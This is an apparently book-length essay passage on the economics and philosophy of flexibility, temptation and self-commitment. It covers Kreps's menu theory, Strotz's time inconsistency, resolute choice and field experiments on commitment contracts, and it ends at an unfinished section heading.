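The formula adds up the utility of the best dish on the menu for each possible taste. It has no separate probabilities because they are built into the utilities, so a likelier taste gets larger numbers. Kreps showed that anyone who ranks menus in this way behaves as if she had a list of possible tastes in her head, but he did not assume that she has one.

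Suppose that two tastes are equally likely. One gives fish 10 and steak 4, and the other gives fish 4 and steak 10. With the probabilities written out, the menus are worth:

| Menu | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Fish only | ½ × 10 + ½ × 4 | 7 |
| Steak only | ½ × 4 + ½ × 10 | 7 |
| Fish and steak | ½ × 10 + ½ × 10 | 10 |

Flexibility is therefore worth 3, the difference between the menu of both dishes and the best single dish. If she were 90 per cent sure she would want fish, fish alone would be worth 9.4 and flexibility only 0.6. If she were certain, flexibility would be worth nothing, because she would judge a menu only by its best dish. So when someone strictly prefers a menu of both dishes to a menu of either one, this suggests she is unsure what she will want.

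These sums put both tastes on one scale, which was hard to do for Aneri's present and later selves. In the menu theory, the diner sets the scale herself. Her ranking shows how much satisfaction of one taste she would give up for the other, but this reflects the weight she gives each taste today, not how strongly she will feel on the night.

The list of tastes is also the same for every menu. That works for restaurants, because booking a table at one that serves steak doesn't make anyone like steak. It works less well for careers, because Aneri's values will depend partly on which job she takes, and a year on the course might change them too.

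### Finding out which tastes she expects

An observer might hope to work backwards from the diner's ranking to the tastes she thinks possible. With Kreps's theorem alone this fails, because very different lists can fit the same ranking. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2001), in *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space*, give an example in which a person simply prefers longer menus to shorter ones. With dishes filled in, two lists that fit her ranking are:

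| | List A, taste 1 | List A, taste 2 | List A, taste 3 | List B, taste 1 | List B, taste 2 | List B, taste 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fish | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Steak | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Pasta | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

On list A, a menu of any one dish scores 4, any two dishes score 5, and all three score 6. On list B, the scores are 3, 5 and 6. Both lists give longer menus higher scores, but they share no tastes, because every taste on list A includes a tie between two dishes and no taste on list B does.

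Dekel and colleagues solved this by letting menus include lotteries. Suppose an observer offers the diner a menu with two items: fish, and a coin toss between steak and pasta. The observer then asks whether she would like to add a coin toss between fish and steak. On list A, the two-item menu is worth 2 + 1.5 + 1.5 = 5, and adding the toss leaves it at 5 because no taste strictly prefers the toss to what is already there. On list B, the two-item menu is worth 2 + 1 + 1.5 = 4.5, and adding the toss raises it to 5 because the toss is the best item for taste 2. The observer can therefore reject list A if she wants the extra toss and list B if she is indifferent to it.

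Dekel and colleagues proved that the list of tastes is essentially unique if each later taste follows expected utility theory. Apart from some technical conditions, the result only requires that the diner not care whether she is allowed to randomise among the items on her menu. They regard this as a weak requirement, which seems right, since someone who knows what she wants by dinner time gains nothing by tossing a coin.

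They were especially interested in people who can't list everything that might happen to them. The diner may be unable to name the events that would put her off fish, but she can still rank menus as if she had a complete list of the tastes that might result. This doesn't help Aneri much, because the theorem derives tastes from a ranking of menus that someone already has, and she is still trying to work out how to rank hers. It therefore does little to answer L. A. Paul, who doubts that Aneri can assign utilities to experiences she can't imagine.

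Even if a person's menu choices identify a unique list of possible tastes, they don't determine how likely each taste is. Suppose the diner thinks she has a one-in-five chance of wanting fish, in which case fish will be worth 25 to her and steak 10. Otherwise, steak will be worth 6.25 and fish 2.5. On average, a menu with either dish alone is still worth 7 and a menu with both is still worth 10, so her menu choices would not distinguish her from the original diner. *Conditional Preference for Flexibility* (Sadowski, 2009) tries to separate how likely a taste is from how much it matters by letting the ranking of menus depend on information the person receives.

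Ahn and Sarver (2013) instead combine her choice of menu with what she later picks from it. If she chooses fish on a fifth of such evenings, and she anticipated this correctly, then an observer can work out both the probabilities and the relative sizes of the utilities. Their method also covers people who completely overlook a taste they later have. This matters because of projection bias. A well-fed office worker who expects to be only slightly tempted by crisps next week will pay too little to keep them on the menu, and a planner who looked only at her choice of menu would copy her mistake.

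### Tastes she does not want to satisfy

The flexibility axiom assumes that the person choosing today wants tomorrow's taste satisfied, whatever it turns out to be. This assumption is easy to miss when the options are fish and steak. In *Opportunity and Preference Learning*, the economist Robert Sugden defends a similar attitude. He pictures a person who regards her future preferences as her own, even if she can't predict them or would now rather have different ones. On this basis, he values her opportunities without listing her possible tastes.

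But people sometimes fear what they may come to want. Suppose a man who gave up drinking two years ago is booking a hotel room, and can ask for a minibar with only juice or one with juice and whisky. He thinks he is equally likely to be calm or to have a craving. When calm, he rates juice 10 and whisky 4, and in a craving these ratings are reversed. These are the same numbers as the diner's, so if he wants both tastes satisfied, the minibar with whisky is worth 10 and the one without it 7.

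He could reasonably refuse to count the craving in this way. He could instead use each taste to predict what he will drink, but judge the result by the calm values he holds today. With only juice in the room, he drinks juice and the result is worth 10. With whisky there too, he drinks juice if he is calm and whisky if he isn't, which is worth ½ × 10 + ½ × 4 = 7. The extra option now lowers the value by 3, the same amount that flexibility was worth to the diner. If he thinks a relapse would be a disaster and rates whisky at −90, even a 5 per cent chance of a craving lowers the value of the minibar with whisky from 10 to 5.

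Dekel and colleagues allow another method, in which a taste can count against a menu. If the craving has a weight of −½, the juice-only minibar is worth ½ × 10 − ½ × 4 = 3 and the minibar with whisky is worth ½ × 10 − ½ × 10 = 0, so he again prefers to do without the whisky. The two methods give different results if the hotel adds alcohol-free beer, which he rates at 10 when calm and 7 in a craving. Judged by his calm values, adding it to the juice makes no difference, because he rates both drinks at 10 when calm. With a negative weight on the craving, adding it lowers the menu's value from 3 to 1.5, because he would enjoy the beer more than the juice during a craving. The negative weight therefore suits someone who wants his craving frustrated. Most people in his position probably just don't want the craving to decide what counts as a good result, and the other method suits them better.

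Either way, he breaks the flexibility axiom and has a good reason to. Dekel and colleagues mention other reasons for wanting a shorter menu, including the effort of thinking about a long one. Economists have also modelled how tempting options can make a menu worse. Sugden accepts that some people would choose external constraints to protect themselves from passing impulses to consume harmful and addictive products, but he considers such cases exceptional.

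He may be right about how often they arise, but the premise can fail without any addiction. Parfit's young nobleman fears a change of ideals, and he could give his later conservatism a negative weight, just as the drinker does with his craving. The calculation works with any weights, so it can't show whether a feared taste is a threat to the person or simply what she will care about when she is older.

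### Paying to keep options open

Keeping options open usually means giving something up, and people may do so even when the options are worth little. Shin and Ariely (2004), in *Keeping Doors Open*, tested this with a computer game that 157 people played for money. Each player had 100 clicks to spend among three rooms. Clicks inside a room paid about 3 cents on average in every room, while moving to another room used a click and paid nothing. All the doors stayed available for some players, but for the rest, the doors to the other two rooms shrank with each click, and a door that a player ignored for 15 clicks disappeared for good.

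Players whose doors could disappear switched rooms 16.70 times on average, compared with 7.47 times for the other players. They earned 14 per cent less than they could have by staying in one room throughout, while the other group earned 8 per cent less. They still switched more than the other group in the last ten clicks, when they had little time left to use anything they learned.

Players had to visit the rooms to find out what they paid, so Shin and Ariely did not treat this first result as proof of irrationality. Ejova, Navarro and Perfors (2009), in *When to Walk Away*, likewise treat a variant of the game as an explore/exploit dilemma, in which a person must divide her effort between learning about other options and using the best one found so far. So in a second experiment, with 105 people, Shin and Ariely gave some players a practice round and told others that all three rooms had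 the same average payoff. The extra information reduced switching overall, but they found no clear sign that it weakened the effect of the disappearing doors. In a final experiment, players could bring back a vanished door. Shin and Ariely concluded from the results that the motive was closer to a dislike of losing options than to a desire for flexibility.

This is good evidence that people can give up too much to keep options open, but the players knew they would want money at the end as much as at the start. Shin and Ariely's opening example, by contrast, is a student who is unsure whether to become a programmer or a poet. To keep both options open, he must keep taking classes in both subjects, which leaves him less expert in each. If he really doesn't know which he will prefer, the extra classes may be worth that loss of expertise.

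### When there is too much to choose from

A long menu of options might also make it harder to choose. Iyengar and Lepper (2000) set up a tasting table in an upmarket grocery shop, with either 6 or 24 jams on display, and gave everyone who stopped a coupon for $1 off a jar. Of the shoppers who passed, 60 per cent stopped at the larger display and 40 per cent at the smaller one. But only 3 per cent of those who stopped at the larger display bought jam, compared with 30 per cent at the smaller one. As a share of everyone who walked past, that is about 2 per cent compared with 12 per cent. Psychologists call this effect choice overload.

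Later researchers had trouble reproducing choice overload. Benjamin Scheibehenne and colleagues repeated the jam study, and a similar one with chocolates, without finding the effect. They also tested 598 people choosing among restaurants, charities and music downloads (Jarrett, 2009, *Is less always more?*). Of the conditions they varied, only having to justify the choice made overload more likely.

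Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd (2010) then combined 63 results from 50 published and unpublished experiments, with 5,036 participants. The average effect was practically zero, at 0.02 standard deviations in the direction of overload (95 per cent confidence interval −0.09 to 0.12), though results varied considerably between experiments. Collins (2014), in *Not the jam study again*, argued that speakers should stop telling the jam story or heavily qualify it. Sugden adds that overload is hard to reconcile with the success of Walmart and Amazon, which offer enormous ranges. Their success is evidence against the idea that large ranges generally drive customers away, but it doesn't show that customers enjoy searching through them.

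An average near zero could mean that the number of options rarely matters, or that it helps in some conditions and hurts in others. Chernev, Böckenholt and Goodman (2015) found support for the second explanation in a meta-analysis of 99 results from 7,202 participants. Overload was more likely when the options were hard to compare, when the task was difficult, when people wanted to spend little effort, and when they were unsure of their preferences. After taking these conditions into account, the overall effect was significant. Because the effect depends on the conditions, no single effect size applies to every shop or pension plan.

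Their finding about unsure preferences is compatible with Kreps's theory, in which a long menu is valuable because the diner does not yet know what she will want. Kreps's diner knows her taste by the time she orders, while an overloaded shopper is still unsure when she reaches the shelf. If the diner learned nothing before ordering, she would expect 7 from either dish, and having both available would gain her nothing. If deciding also reduced that value by 1, the longer menu would be worth 6, and she would do better to book the fish in advance. Aneri's year on the course is worthwhile only if she will know more about what she wants at the end of it.

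## Is it rational to bind your later self?

Delaying a choice helps someone who doesn't yet know what she will want. But a person may know what she will want later and prefer now that she not get it. Schelling's *Ethics, Law, and the Exercise of Self-Command* (1982) describes a hotel guest who knows he will want to watch the late film. Usually, he would have reason to ask for a room with a television. But if he now wants his later self to go to sleep instead, he has reason to ask for a room without one, and he might even pay extra to have the set disconnected.

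Asking for that room is self-constraint, which means placing an external restriction on one's own future options. He could instead take a room with a television and leave it off, which is self-command, or keeping to a resolution by will alone. (Schelling uses "self-command" for both.)

### Why people abandon their own plans

Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, asked when a person who has made the best plan she can will still want to follow it later, if everything turns out as she expected. In his model, she adds up the utility she will get on each date, giving each date a weight that depends on how far away it is. If D(n) is the weight on utility n days away, with D(0) = 1, then on day s she values a plan at

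V = Σₜ D(t − s) u(t)

Strotz showed that she can be sure she will want to keep to her plans only if D(n) = kⁿ for some constant k. This is exponential discounting, in which each extra day of delay reduces the weight by the same proportion.

To see why, suppose she is choosing between something good on Tuesday and something better on Wednesday. Her choice depends on the ratio of the two days' weights. If k is 0.9, the weights are 0.9 and 0.81 on Monday, and 1 and 0.9 on Tuesday. The ratio is 10 to 9 both times, so she doesn't change her mind. With any other pattern of discounting by delay, the ratio of the weights for some pair of dates changes as they approach, so some choices between those dates will reverse. Giving extra weight to a particular date doesn't cause reversals. Someone who especially values champagne on her birthday gives it the same extra weight a year ahead as on the day.

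The most common departure from exponential discounting is present bias, giving extra weight to whatever happens now. In the simplest version, a person gives today full weight and every later day a weight of one half, like the chooser in Read and van Leeuwen's snack illustration. Suppose a task lowers her utility by 6 units on Tuesday and raises it by 8 on Wednesday.

| When she considers the task | Calculation | Value |
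|---|---|---|
| Monday | ½ × (−6) + ½ × 8 | +1 |
| Tuesday | −6 + ½ × 8 | −2 |

On Monday she wants to do the task on Tuesday, but on Tuesday she no longer wants to. Impatience alone would not cause this reversal. An exponential discounter with k = ½, who cares even less about Wednesday, values the task at −1 on Monday and −2 on Tuesday, so she never plans to do it.

Ainslie (2006), in *A Selectionist Model of the Ego*, reports that experiments on people and animals have repeatedly found hyperbolic discounting, in which value falls steeply over short delays and more slowly after that. Strotz suspected that most people are born discounting in roughly this way, and that parents and social pressure teach them to plan as if they discounted at a constant rate.

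### Naive, sophisticated and committed planners

A naive planner doesn't foresee the reversal. On Monday she schedules the task for Tuesday, and on Tuesday she drops it. If she can reschedule, doing it on Wednesday again looks worth +1, so she plans to do it then, and she may keep postponing it indefinitely. If she also spends 0.5 on materials each time, she ends up worse off than if she had never planned to do the task.

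A sophisticated planner knows on Monday that she won't do the task on Tuesday, so she doesn't buy the materials. She avoids the naive planner's losses but still doesn't get the benefit of the task.

She could get that benefit by committing herself in advance. Suppose she gives a friend a deposit worth 3 units, which the friend will keep if she hasn't done the task by Tuesday night. On Tuesday she compares −2 for doing the task with −3 for losing the deposit, and does the task. She gets the deposit back, and by her Monday valuation she has gained 1. Strotz committed himself in a similar way by having his university spread nine months' salary over twelve, although he could have earned interest by taking it sooner.

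He thought the real puzzle was why people don't do this more often, and he answered that they are uncertain about their future tastes and opportunities. Suppose she has bound herself with no way out, and there is a one-in-seven chance that illness will raise the effort of Tuesday's task from 6 to 20. The average effort is then 8, which cancels the benefit.

If she can't commit herself, she can still follow what Strotz calls consistent planning. She rejects every plan she knows she would abandon, and chooses the best of the rest. To do this, she works backwards, predicting her last decision, then using that prediction to choose the one before it, and so on.

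Foresight of this kind may change very little. Suppose a woman has £1,200 to spend over three months, has the same present bias, and gains the same amount of utility from each doubling of a month's spending. If she is naive, she spends £600 in the first month and plans to spend £300 in each of the others, but in the second month she spends £400 and leaves £200 for the third. If she foresees this, she still spends £600 in the first month. Knowing that she will misuse her savings makes saving less attractive, but knowing that she will be short of money in the third month makes it more attractive, and the two effects cancel out. Robert Pollak showed in 1968 that naive and sophisticated people always save the same amount when their utility takes this form.

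Even when foresight helps, the best plan may be impossible to carry out. In a 1976 paper on changing tastes, Peter Hammond discussed a potential addict who would most like to try a drug and then stop. His second choice is never to start, and his last is addiction. But once he has tried the drug, he will prefer to keep taking it. If he is naive, he tries it and becomes addicted. If he plans consistently, he treats his later decision as a fact to plan around and never starts, which is only his second choice.

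### When resisting is a cost

In Strotz's model, a person who faces a temptation does whatever her later preferences favour. Real people often resist, and find it unpleasant. Gul and Pesendorfer (2001), in *Temptation and Self-Control*, added this to the theory of menus with an axiom they call set betweenness:

If A ≽ B, then A ≽ A ∪ B ≽ B

In words, if she likes menu A at least as much as menu B, then a menu combining them is no better than A and no worse than B. This departs from Kreps's flexibility axiom, because something on B may tempt her away from A, or make her struggle to resist it. Gul and Pesendorfer proved that a person who satisfies this axiom, along with standard conditions from expected utility theory, ranks menus by

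U(A) = max [u(x) + v(x)] − max v(y), where x and y each run over the items on A

Here u(x) is how good she thinks x is when it is the only option, and v(x) is how tempting it is. She chooses the item with the highest u(x) + v(x). The cost of self-control is how much higher v is for the most tempting item than for the one she chooses.

Suppose salad has a u of 10 and a v of 1, and cake has a u of 4 and a v of 5.

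| Menu | What she eats | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salad | Salad | 11 − 1 | 10 |
| Salad and cake | Salad | 11 − 5 | 6 |
| Cake | Cake | 9 − 5 | 4 |

She eats salad whether or not there is cake, but she would rather go to a restaurant that doesn't serve cake, because turning it down lowers her utility by 4. Someone who looked only at what she ate would see no reason for her to prefer that restaurant. If the cake's v were 9, she would give in, and the menu with both would be worth 4, the same as cake alone.

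Set betweenness doesn't fit every kind of temptation. Suppose that salad is worth 10 to her, but having to resist a food she craves reduces that value by 4, and she is equally likely to crave cake or crisps. A menu of salad and cake is worth 8 on average, as is a menu of salad and crisps. A menu with all three is worth only 6, less than either, because it always includes the food she craves. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2009) argue in *Temptation-Driven Preferences* that the axiom is too restrictive for reasons like this.

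Gul and Pesendorfer also conclude that removing a temptation makes a person unambiguously better off in the temptation model, but not in Strotz's. In Strotz's model, the earlier and later selves have different preferences, so removing an option that the later self wants makes the later self worse off. In the temptation model, the person has the same preferences throughout and never wanted to face the temptation. But Gul and Pesendorfer acknowledge that the two models predict the same behaviour for someone who always gives in. Her choices therefore can't show which account of her welfare is right. The temptation model gives a clearer answer because it treats the craving as a burden on her rather than as a later self's preference.

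### Keeping a resolution without chains

Some philosophers think a rational person doesn't need deposits or restricted menus. Edward McClennen, in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990), defended "resolute choice", in which a person carries out a plan because she adopted it. A resolute person would do the task on Tuesday without paying anyone to hold her to it, and could still stop if she fell ill. Standard theory doesn't allow for this. *Team Reasoning, Framing and Self-Control* (Gold, 2013) explains that, in that theory, a person can control her later selves only by changing their options or incentives. Gold proposes that she instead reason as a single agent who extends over time.

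It is hard to explain why she should do the task on Tuesday, when she no longer wants to. Suppose breaking her resolution would make her feel guilty, and the guilt would leave her 3 units worse off. Then she does want to do the task after all, and the guilt works just like the deposit. But if she would feel no guilt, doing the task means accepting what she now considers a loss of 2 units because of a decision she made on Monday. Strotz considered it irrational to follow a plan merely because it used to be the best one. *Rational self-commitment* similarly questions how Ulysses, the hero of Homer's *Odyssey*, could be justified in going home simply because he had decided to.

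McClennen answered that resolute people do better than those who have to use up resources to commit themselves or give up their best plans. That is a good reason to want to be resolute, but it doesn't show that she has a reason to do the task on Tuesday. David Gauthier proposed a stricter test in the 1990s. Roughly, a person should carry out a plan only if, by her standards at the time, this leaves her better off than if she had never adopted it. The test works well for exchanges. If a neighbour helped with a farmer's harvest because the farmer sincerely intended to return the favour, the farmer may do better by helping in return than if they had never made the arrangement. Tuesday's task fails the test, because doing it is worth −2 to her and never having planned it would have been worth 0.

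The case for resolution is stronger if she faces the same task every day. On Tuesday, doing that day's task is worth −2 to her, but each later task is worth +1, because its effort and its benefit are both still in the future. With six more tasks to come, doing all seven is worth +4. She would most like to skip today's task and do the other six, which would be worth +6. But if skipping today's task meant she would skip the rest too, she would get 0 instead of +4.

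*On Defecting On Yourself*, a forum post about a man trying to give up drinking, makes a similar argument. If he drinks today, he will find it harder to believe that he will stop tomorrow. The post concludes that he must either stop for good or never stop. That seems too strong, since plenty of people break a resolution once and go back to it. With the numbers above, and if she would otherwise do the remaining tasks, she should do today's task if the chance that one lapse leads to complete failure is greater than one in three. If she thinks the chance is smaller, perhaps because today is her sister's wedding, she has no such reason to do it.

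*A Planning Agent's Self-Governance Over Time* (Bratman 2017) gives plans a larger role in explaining how people run their lives. Almost everything people do is part of some longer plan, which settles certain questions in advance so that they can get on with the rest. Someone who reopened every question whenever her mood changed could hardly finish a degree. Bratman has also argued elsewhere that expected regret matters. On Wednesday, the woman will be glad if she has done the task and sorry if she hasn't, and she can take that into account on Tuesday. This is a reason not to reconsider lightly, but it is less clear that it binds someone who has thought about Wednesday's regret and still prefers to stop.

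### Whose side to take

Ulysses wanted to hear the Sirens, whose song lured sailors to their deaths. He had his crew tie him to the mast and told them to tighten the ropes if he begged for release. Jon Elster, in *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979), considers him not fully rational, because a fully rational man would not have needed the ropes, but sensible enough to get what he wanted indirectly. This view favors what Ulysses wanted when he gave the orders over his later wish to be released.

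According to Schelling, Elster justifies taking that side on the grounds that usually one self plans ahead and tries to restrict the other, while the other thinks only about the current episode. Elster proposes that this difference helps show which self is authentic.

Present bias gives some support to this idea. On Monday, the woman gives the task's effort and its benefit equal weight, while on Tuesday she gives the benefit only half as much weight as the effort. Her Monday view is more even-handed, and she will agree with it on Wednesday. Strotz would likewise trust a man to divide his money between 1960 and 1970, and let him bind himself to the result, as long as the arrangement didn't begin for a couple of years. He was more worried about commitments that bring immediate pleasure and have drawbacks later.

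But it is also easy to be brave when a choice is far off. In *The intimate contest for self-command* (1980), Schelling recalls resolving as a boy to toughen himself by sleeping with one blanket too few. He made that decision every evening, when he was warm and didn't have to lie there shivering, and then woke up cold in the night and cursed the boy who had made it. Projection bias leads to the same kind of mistake.

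Planning well also doesn't make a person's aims good. A woman with anorexia may plan her meals carefully, but few people would side with the self that wants to starve for that reason. The impulsive self can plan too. Schelling imagines the law enforcing promises that people make to themselves, and worries that Mr Hyde might make the first promise and oblige Dr Jekyll to keep the potion in the house. Cowen, in *Self-Constraint versus Self-Liberation*, writes that this literature usually describes a split between a rational long-run self and an impulsive short-run one. That description leaves out people who plan too much and might be better off leaving their diaries at home when they go on holiday.

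Schelling's main example is a scene from an early film of *Moby Dick*. Captain Ahab has lost his leg, and three sailors hold him down while the blacksmith burns the wound closed with a hot iron. He begs them to stop, even though he knows he may die without the treatment. Schelling first thought this was an easy case, because Ahab would surely thank the sailors afterwards, but he came to doubt what those thanks would prove. A man no longer in pain can easily say the treatment was worth it. If Ahab then learned that his other leg needed the same treatment, he might want to take back his thanks, in case the sailors took them as a request to do it again.

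Schelling concluded that he couldn't weigh an hour of extreme pain against the rest of a life, even his own, any more than he could weigh one person's pain against another's life. He still sided with the Ahab who wanted to live, but he called this taking sides and noticed that he was not in pain when he did it. He also suggested that looking for the authentic self might be a mistake, because both selves may be authentic. If so, the problem is how to treat two conflicting claims fairly, as it would be with two people.

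*Which side are you on?* (Read, 2006) connects the ethics of self-command with impulsivity, hyperbolic discounting and personal identity. Identity matters because the case for binding depends on how separate the selves are. If Monday's woman and Tuesday's woman are one person, the task gives her a burden of 6 and a benefit of 8, and the deposit helps her come out ahead. If they are more like two people, Monday's woman makes Tuesday's woman do the work and Wednesday's woman gets the benefit. A defender of the planner then has to explain why Tuesday's woman should accept this. One answer is that the other two outnumber her, but being a majority does not by itself entitle people to impose burdens on a minority when they really are different people.

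### Weakness and disagreement

These doubts apply less strongly when the later self still accepts the plan's aim, as when someone expects to be weak at the crucial moment rather than to change her mind. What she would choose for other occasions helps to distinguish the two cases. On Tuesday, the present-biased woman refuses to do that day's task but would sign up to do Thursday's, which is worth +1 to her. She still accepts the policy and rejects only Tuesday's instance of it. If Parfit's nobleman becomes a conservative, by contrast, he will want to keep his land this year and every year, and will be able to give his reasons.

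When the woman binds herself, she protects an aim that she will still hold, so the deposit can reasonably be called a form of help. The young nobleman can also be acting rationally, since signing the document is a good way to get the land to the peasants. But he can't claim to be doing it for the older man's sake. He is acting against the older man, and the document will bind the older man even if he has learned something that justifies his change of mind. Sugden's approach leaves little room for self-constraint in either case, which Christian Schubert considers psychologically unrealistic.

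The test is less useful for cravings that last. A smoker who always wants the next cigarette, and is never ready to give up the one after it, looks like someone who has changed her mind. But she may still believe that smoking is ruining her life, so it helps to ask what she thinks as well as what she would sign. Helping someone resist a craving is also not always right. Schelling thinks some attempts to stop smoking are so likely to fail that the person would be better off giving in.

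American law mostly doesn't enforce promises meant to bind a person's later self. Schelling points out that a health farm can't hold a guest who wants to leave, even if she signed a contract asking it to keep her until she had lost weight. He favors cautious experiments with enforcing such promises but lists several dangers. A smoker who has promised to pay a penalty if she smokes might learn that she is dying of something else and may as well smoke. Employers and judges might also demand "voluntary" promises from people who are in no position to refuse.

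The law sometimes imposes a delay, for example before a marriage. This can stop someone who is acting on an impulse that will pass before the waiting period ends, but not the older nobleman, who will still want his land afterward.

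## Do people want to be bound, and does it help them?

How far the law should help people bind themselves depends partly on how many people want to, and economists disagree about that. Sugden, answering criticism from Christian Schubert, regards such people as exceptions. Schubert thinks people commonly want constraints that protect them from strong passing emotions, spare them from having too many options, or help them see their own choices as coherent.

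To find out who is right, researchers can offer people a restriction and see whether they accept it, but the offer must have no attraction apart from the restriction itself. A pension that locks up savings until retirement doesn't count if it also brings a tax break. Laibson (2015) uses "commitment" in this strict sense in *Why don't present-biased agents make commitments?*, and also excludes restrictions that give someone an advantage over other people in the household, such as an account that keeps money away from a husband. Paying for a restriction is better evidence of wanting it than accepting it for free, since someone with no strong feelings might accept anything free.

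### How many people accept a restriction

In *Tying Odysseus to the Mast*, Ashraf, Karlan and Yin (2006) ran one of the best-known tests of whether people want to be bound, working with a rural bank in the Philippines. They offered 710 randomly chosen clients an account that paid the same 4 per cent interest as an ordinary one. The only difference was that clients couldn't withdraw their money, except in emergencies such as illness, until they reached a date or savings target they had set themselves. Of these clients, 202 (28 per cent) opened the account.

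Women whose survey answers suggested present bias were about 16 percentage points more likely than other women to open the account, though the estimate is imprecise. There was little difference among men. Some people who opened the account may have wanted to restrict other people's access to the money. Ashraf and colleagues considered whether wives were hiding money from their husbands, but single women were, if anything, more likely than married women to sign up. Single women could still have been hiding money from parents or other relatives, because most single women in the Philippines live in extended households.

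Fewer people accept when they could lose their own money. Also in the Philippines, Giné, Karlan and Zinman (2010), in *Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is*, offered smokers an account to help them quit, and only 11 per cent accepted. Those who did deposited money for six months and then took a urine test for nicotine. They got the money back if they passed, and it went to charity if they failed.

*Who Chooses Commitment?* (Carrera, Royer and colleagues, 2019) collects take-up figures for commitment contracts from 33 studies, ranging from below 10 per cent to 93 per cent. Among contracts with penalties, average take-up was 22 per cent when people staked their own money and 47 per cent when the researchers supplied it. In a 2015 study of exercise among workers at a large American company, 12 per cent accepted a contract that put money they had earned at risk. In Frank Schilbach's study of drinking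 in India, people chose between a guaranteed payment and the same amount paid only if they stayed sober, and between 31 and 55 per cent chose the conditional payment.

People seldom pay much to be restricted. Laibson cites an experiment by Ned Augenblick and colleagues in which commitment was popular when free but not when it had a price. He also observes that businesses have sold very little commitment unless behavioural economists or their students were involved. There are some exceptions, such as the banks near the one in the savings experiment, which already offered locked boxes to which only the bank had the key.

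### Accepting without wanting to be bound

Carrera and colleagues also ran their own experiment with 1,248 members of a gym in the American Midwest. Members could choose $80 outright or $80 only if they visited the gym at least a certain number of times in the next four weeks. The conditional payment was chosen by 64 per cent of members when the target was 8 visits, 49 per cent when it was 12, and 32 per cent when it was 16. Nobody could earn more by accepting the condition, so this looks like strong demand for help with self-control.

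But the researchers also offered members $80 for visiting *fewer* than 8, 12 or 16 times. Between 27 and 34 per cent accepted these contracts. Nearly half of the people who accepted a contract to go more also accepted the opposite contract at the same threshold, such as one for at least 12 visits and one for at most 11. It's hard to see how either wanting to exercise more or wanting to exercise less could explain both choices.

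Carrera and colleagues suggest that people misjudge what a contract is worth to them, or feel some pressure to say yes. Careless reading doesn't seem to be the explanation, since only 3.5 per cent of members failed an attention check, and those who expected to make frequent visits rated their chances as better under the "more" contract and worse under the "fewer" one.

Even random mistakes can make a rare wish look more common than it is. Suppose that 5 per cent of people want a contract, and that everyone has a 10 per cent chance of giving the wrong answer. Then 4.5 per cent of the group will accept because they want it and 9.5 per cent will accept by mistake. Take-up will be 14 per cent, almost three times the true demand.

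Counting only the members who accepted a "more" contract and refused the matching "fewer" one doesn't seem to correct for this. About a quarter of members did so at 12 visits, but their answers to other questions give no sign that they had an unusually strong wish to change. The researchers had asked members how often they would go if they earned a fixed amount per visit, and how much they would pay for that arrangement. Someone who expects to do what she wants should pay no more than she expects to earn, so a member who would pay more presumably values the push to exercise. Members who valued the push more were hardly any more likely to accept a "more" contract, whether or not they also accepted a "fewer" one.

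The researchers also showed some members their past attendance and told them that people at this gym tended to overestimate how often they would go. This made members value the push more but reduced take-up of the "more" contracts by 8 percentage points. In the published version, Carrera and colleagues conclude that take-up partly reflects noise and people's mistaken beliefs about their own self-control. A member who wrongly expects to go 12 times anyway may accept the contract because she sees little risk in it.

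### Refusing although one needs help

Refusing a contract doesn't show that someone has no trouble keeping to her plans, either. Laibson considers a woman who has to do an unpleasant task, such as filling in pension forms. The effort varies from day to day, and she learns how much the task will take only when the day comes. Each day she leaves it undone costs her $5. She is present-biased, so she gives everything after today a weight of 0.7. The day before she can start, she may bind herself to do the task the next day, however hard it turns out to be, or leave herself free to choose the day.

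The table gives her expected total cost from effort and delay, calculated from Laibson's model. Her effort costs $20 on average in both columns, and every value in the range is equally likely. The wider range comes from his example.

| | Effort from $0 to $40 | Effort from $15 to $25 |
|---|---|---|
| Bound to do it tomorrow | $20.00 | $20.00 |
| Free to choose the day | $15.97 | $23.07 |
| Free, as she would predict if she thought the weight was 0.85 | $15.23 | $20.72 |

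When effort varies widely, she does better to stay free, because she can wait for an easy day. Without present bias, her expected total cost would be $15. Procrastination adds only about $1 to that, while binding herself would cost her an extra $4.

In the second column there are no very easy days to wait for, and binding herself saves about $3. She may still refuse, because setting up the contract could cost $5 in time and fees, by Laibson's crude estimate. And if she underestimates her present bias, as in the last row, she expects to save only 72 cents. Laibson concludes that present-biased people will want commitment only in special cases. The experiments can therefore miss people who would benefit from being bound but don't realise it.

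People can also end up bound without signing a contract. In *Private Paternalism, the Commitment Puzzle, and Model-Free Equilibrium*, Laibson (2018) suggests that they may join organisations whose past members have done well, without working out why. An employee might choose a firm because its retired staff seem comfortable, then find that it puts part of her pay into a pension she can't withdraw from early. She might have refused the same constraint if a bank had offered it separately.

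### Changing what people do

Commitment contracts change behaviour, though often for only some of the people who sign up. In the Philippine savings experiment, clients who were offered the locked account increased their balances over a year by an average of 411 pesos (about $8) more than clients who were offered nothing. This extra saving equalled about 80 per cent of what they had held at the start. The comparison includes clients who turned the account down, so it measures the effect of the offer.

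Ashraf and colleagues also sent marketers to a third group to encourage them to save in their ordinary accounts. Clients offered the locked account increased their savings by an average of 288 pesos more than this group, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out no effect. They were also 5.6 percentage points more likely to increase their savings, a statistically significant difference. Half of the new accounts never received a second deposit. J-PAL (2021), a research network that tests anti-poverty programmes, reports a similar pattern in a review of 21 commitment savings products. More than 20 per cent of the people offered each product opened an account, but they didn't always use it.

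Smokers who were offered the deposit contract were 3 percentage points more likely to pass the nicotine test after six months than those who weren't. The difference persisted in surprise tests at twelve months, when nobody had money at stake. Only 11 per cent signed up, so if the whole difference came from them, the contract raised their chance of passing by about 27 points. Giné and colleagues disclose that Karlan was president of stickK.com, which offers commitment contracts online, and that Zinman was on its research advisory board.

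At the gym, Carrera and colleagues randomly offered some members the $80 reward for making 12 visits, whether or not they had chosen the contract. Compared with similar members who had no incentive, those who had wanted the contract made 3.5 more visits over the four weeks, and those who had not wanted it made 4.0 more. Wanting the contract was therefore a poor predictor of whose behaviour it would change.

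### Who is better off, and by what standard

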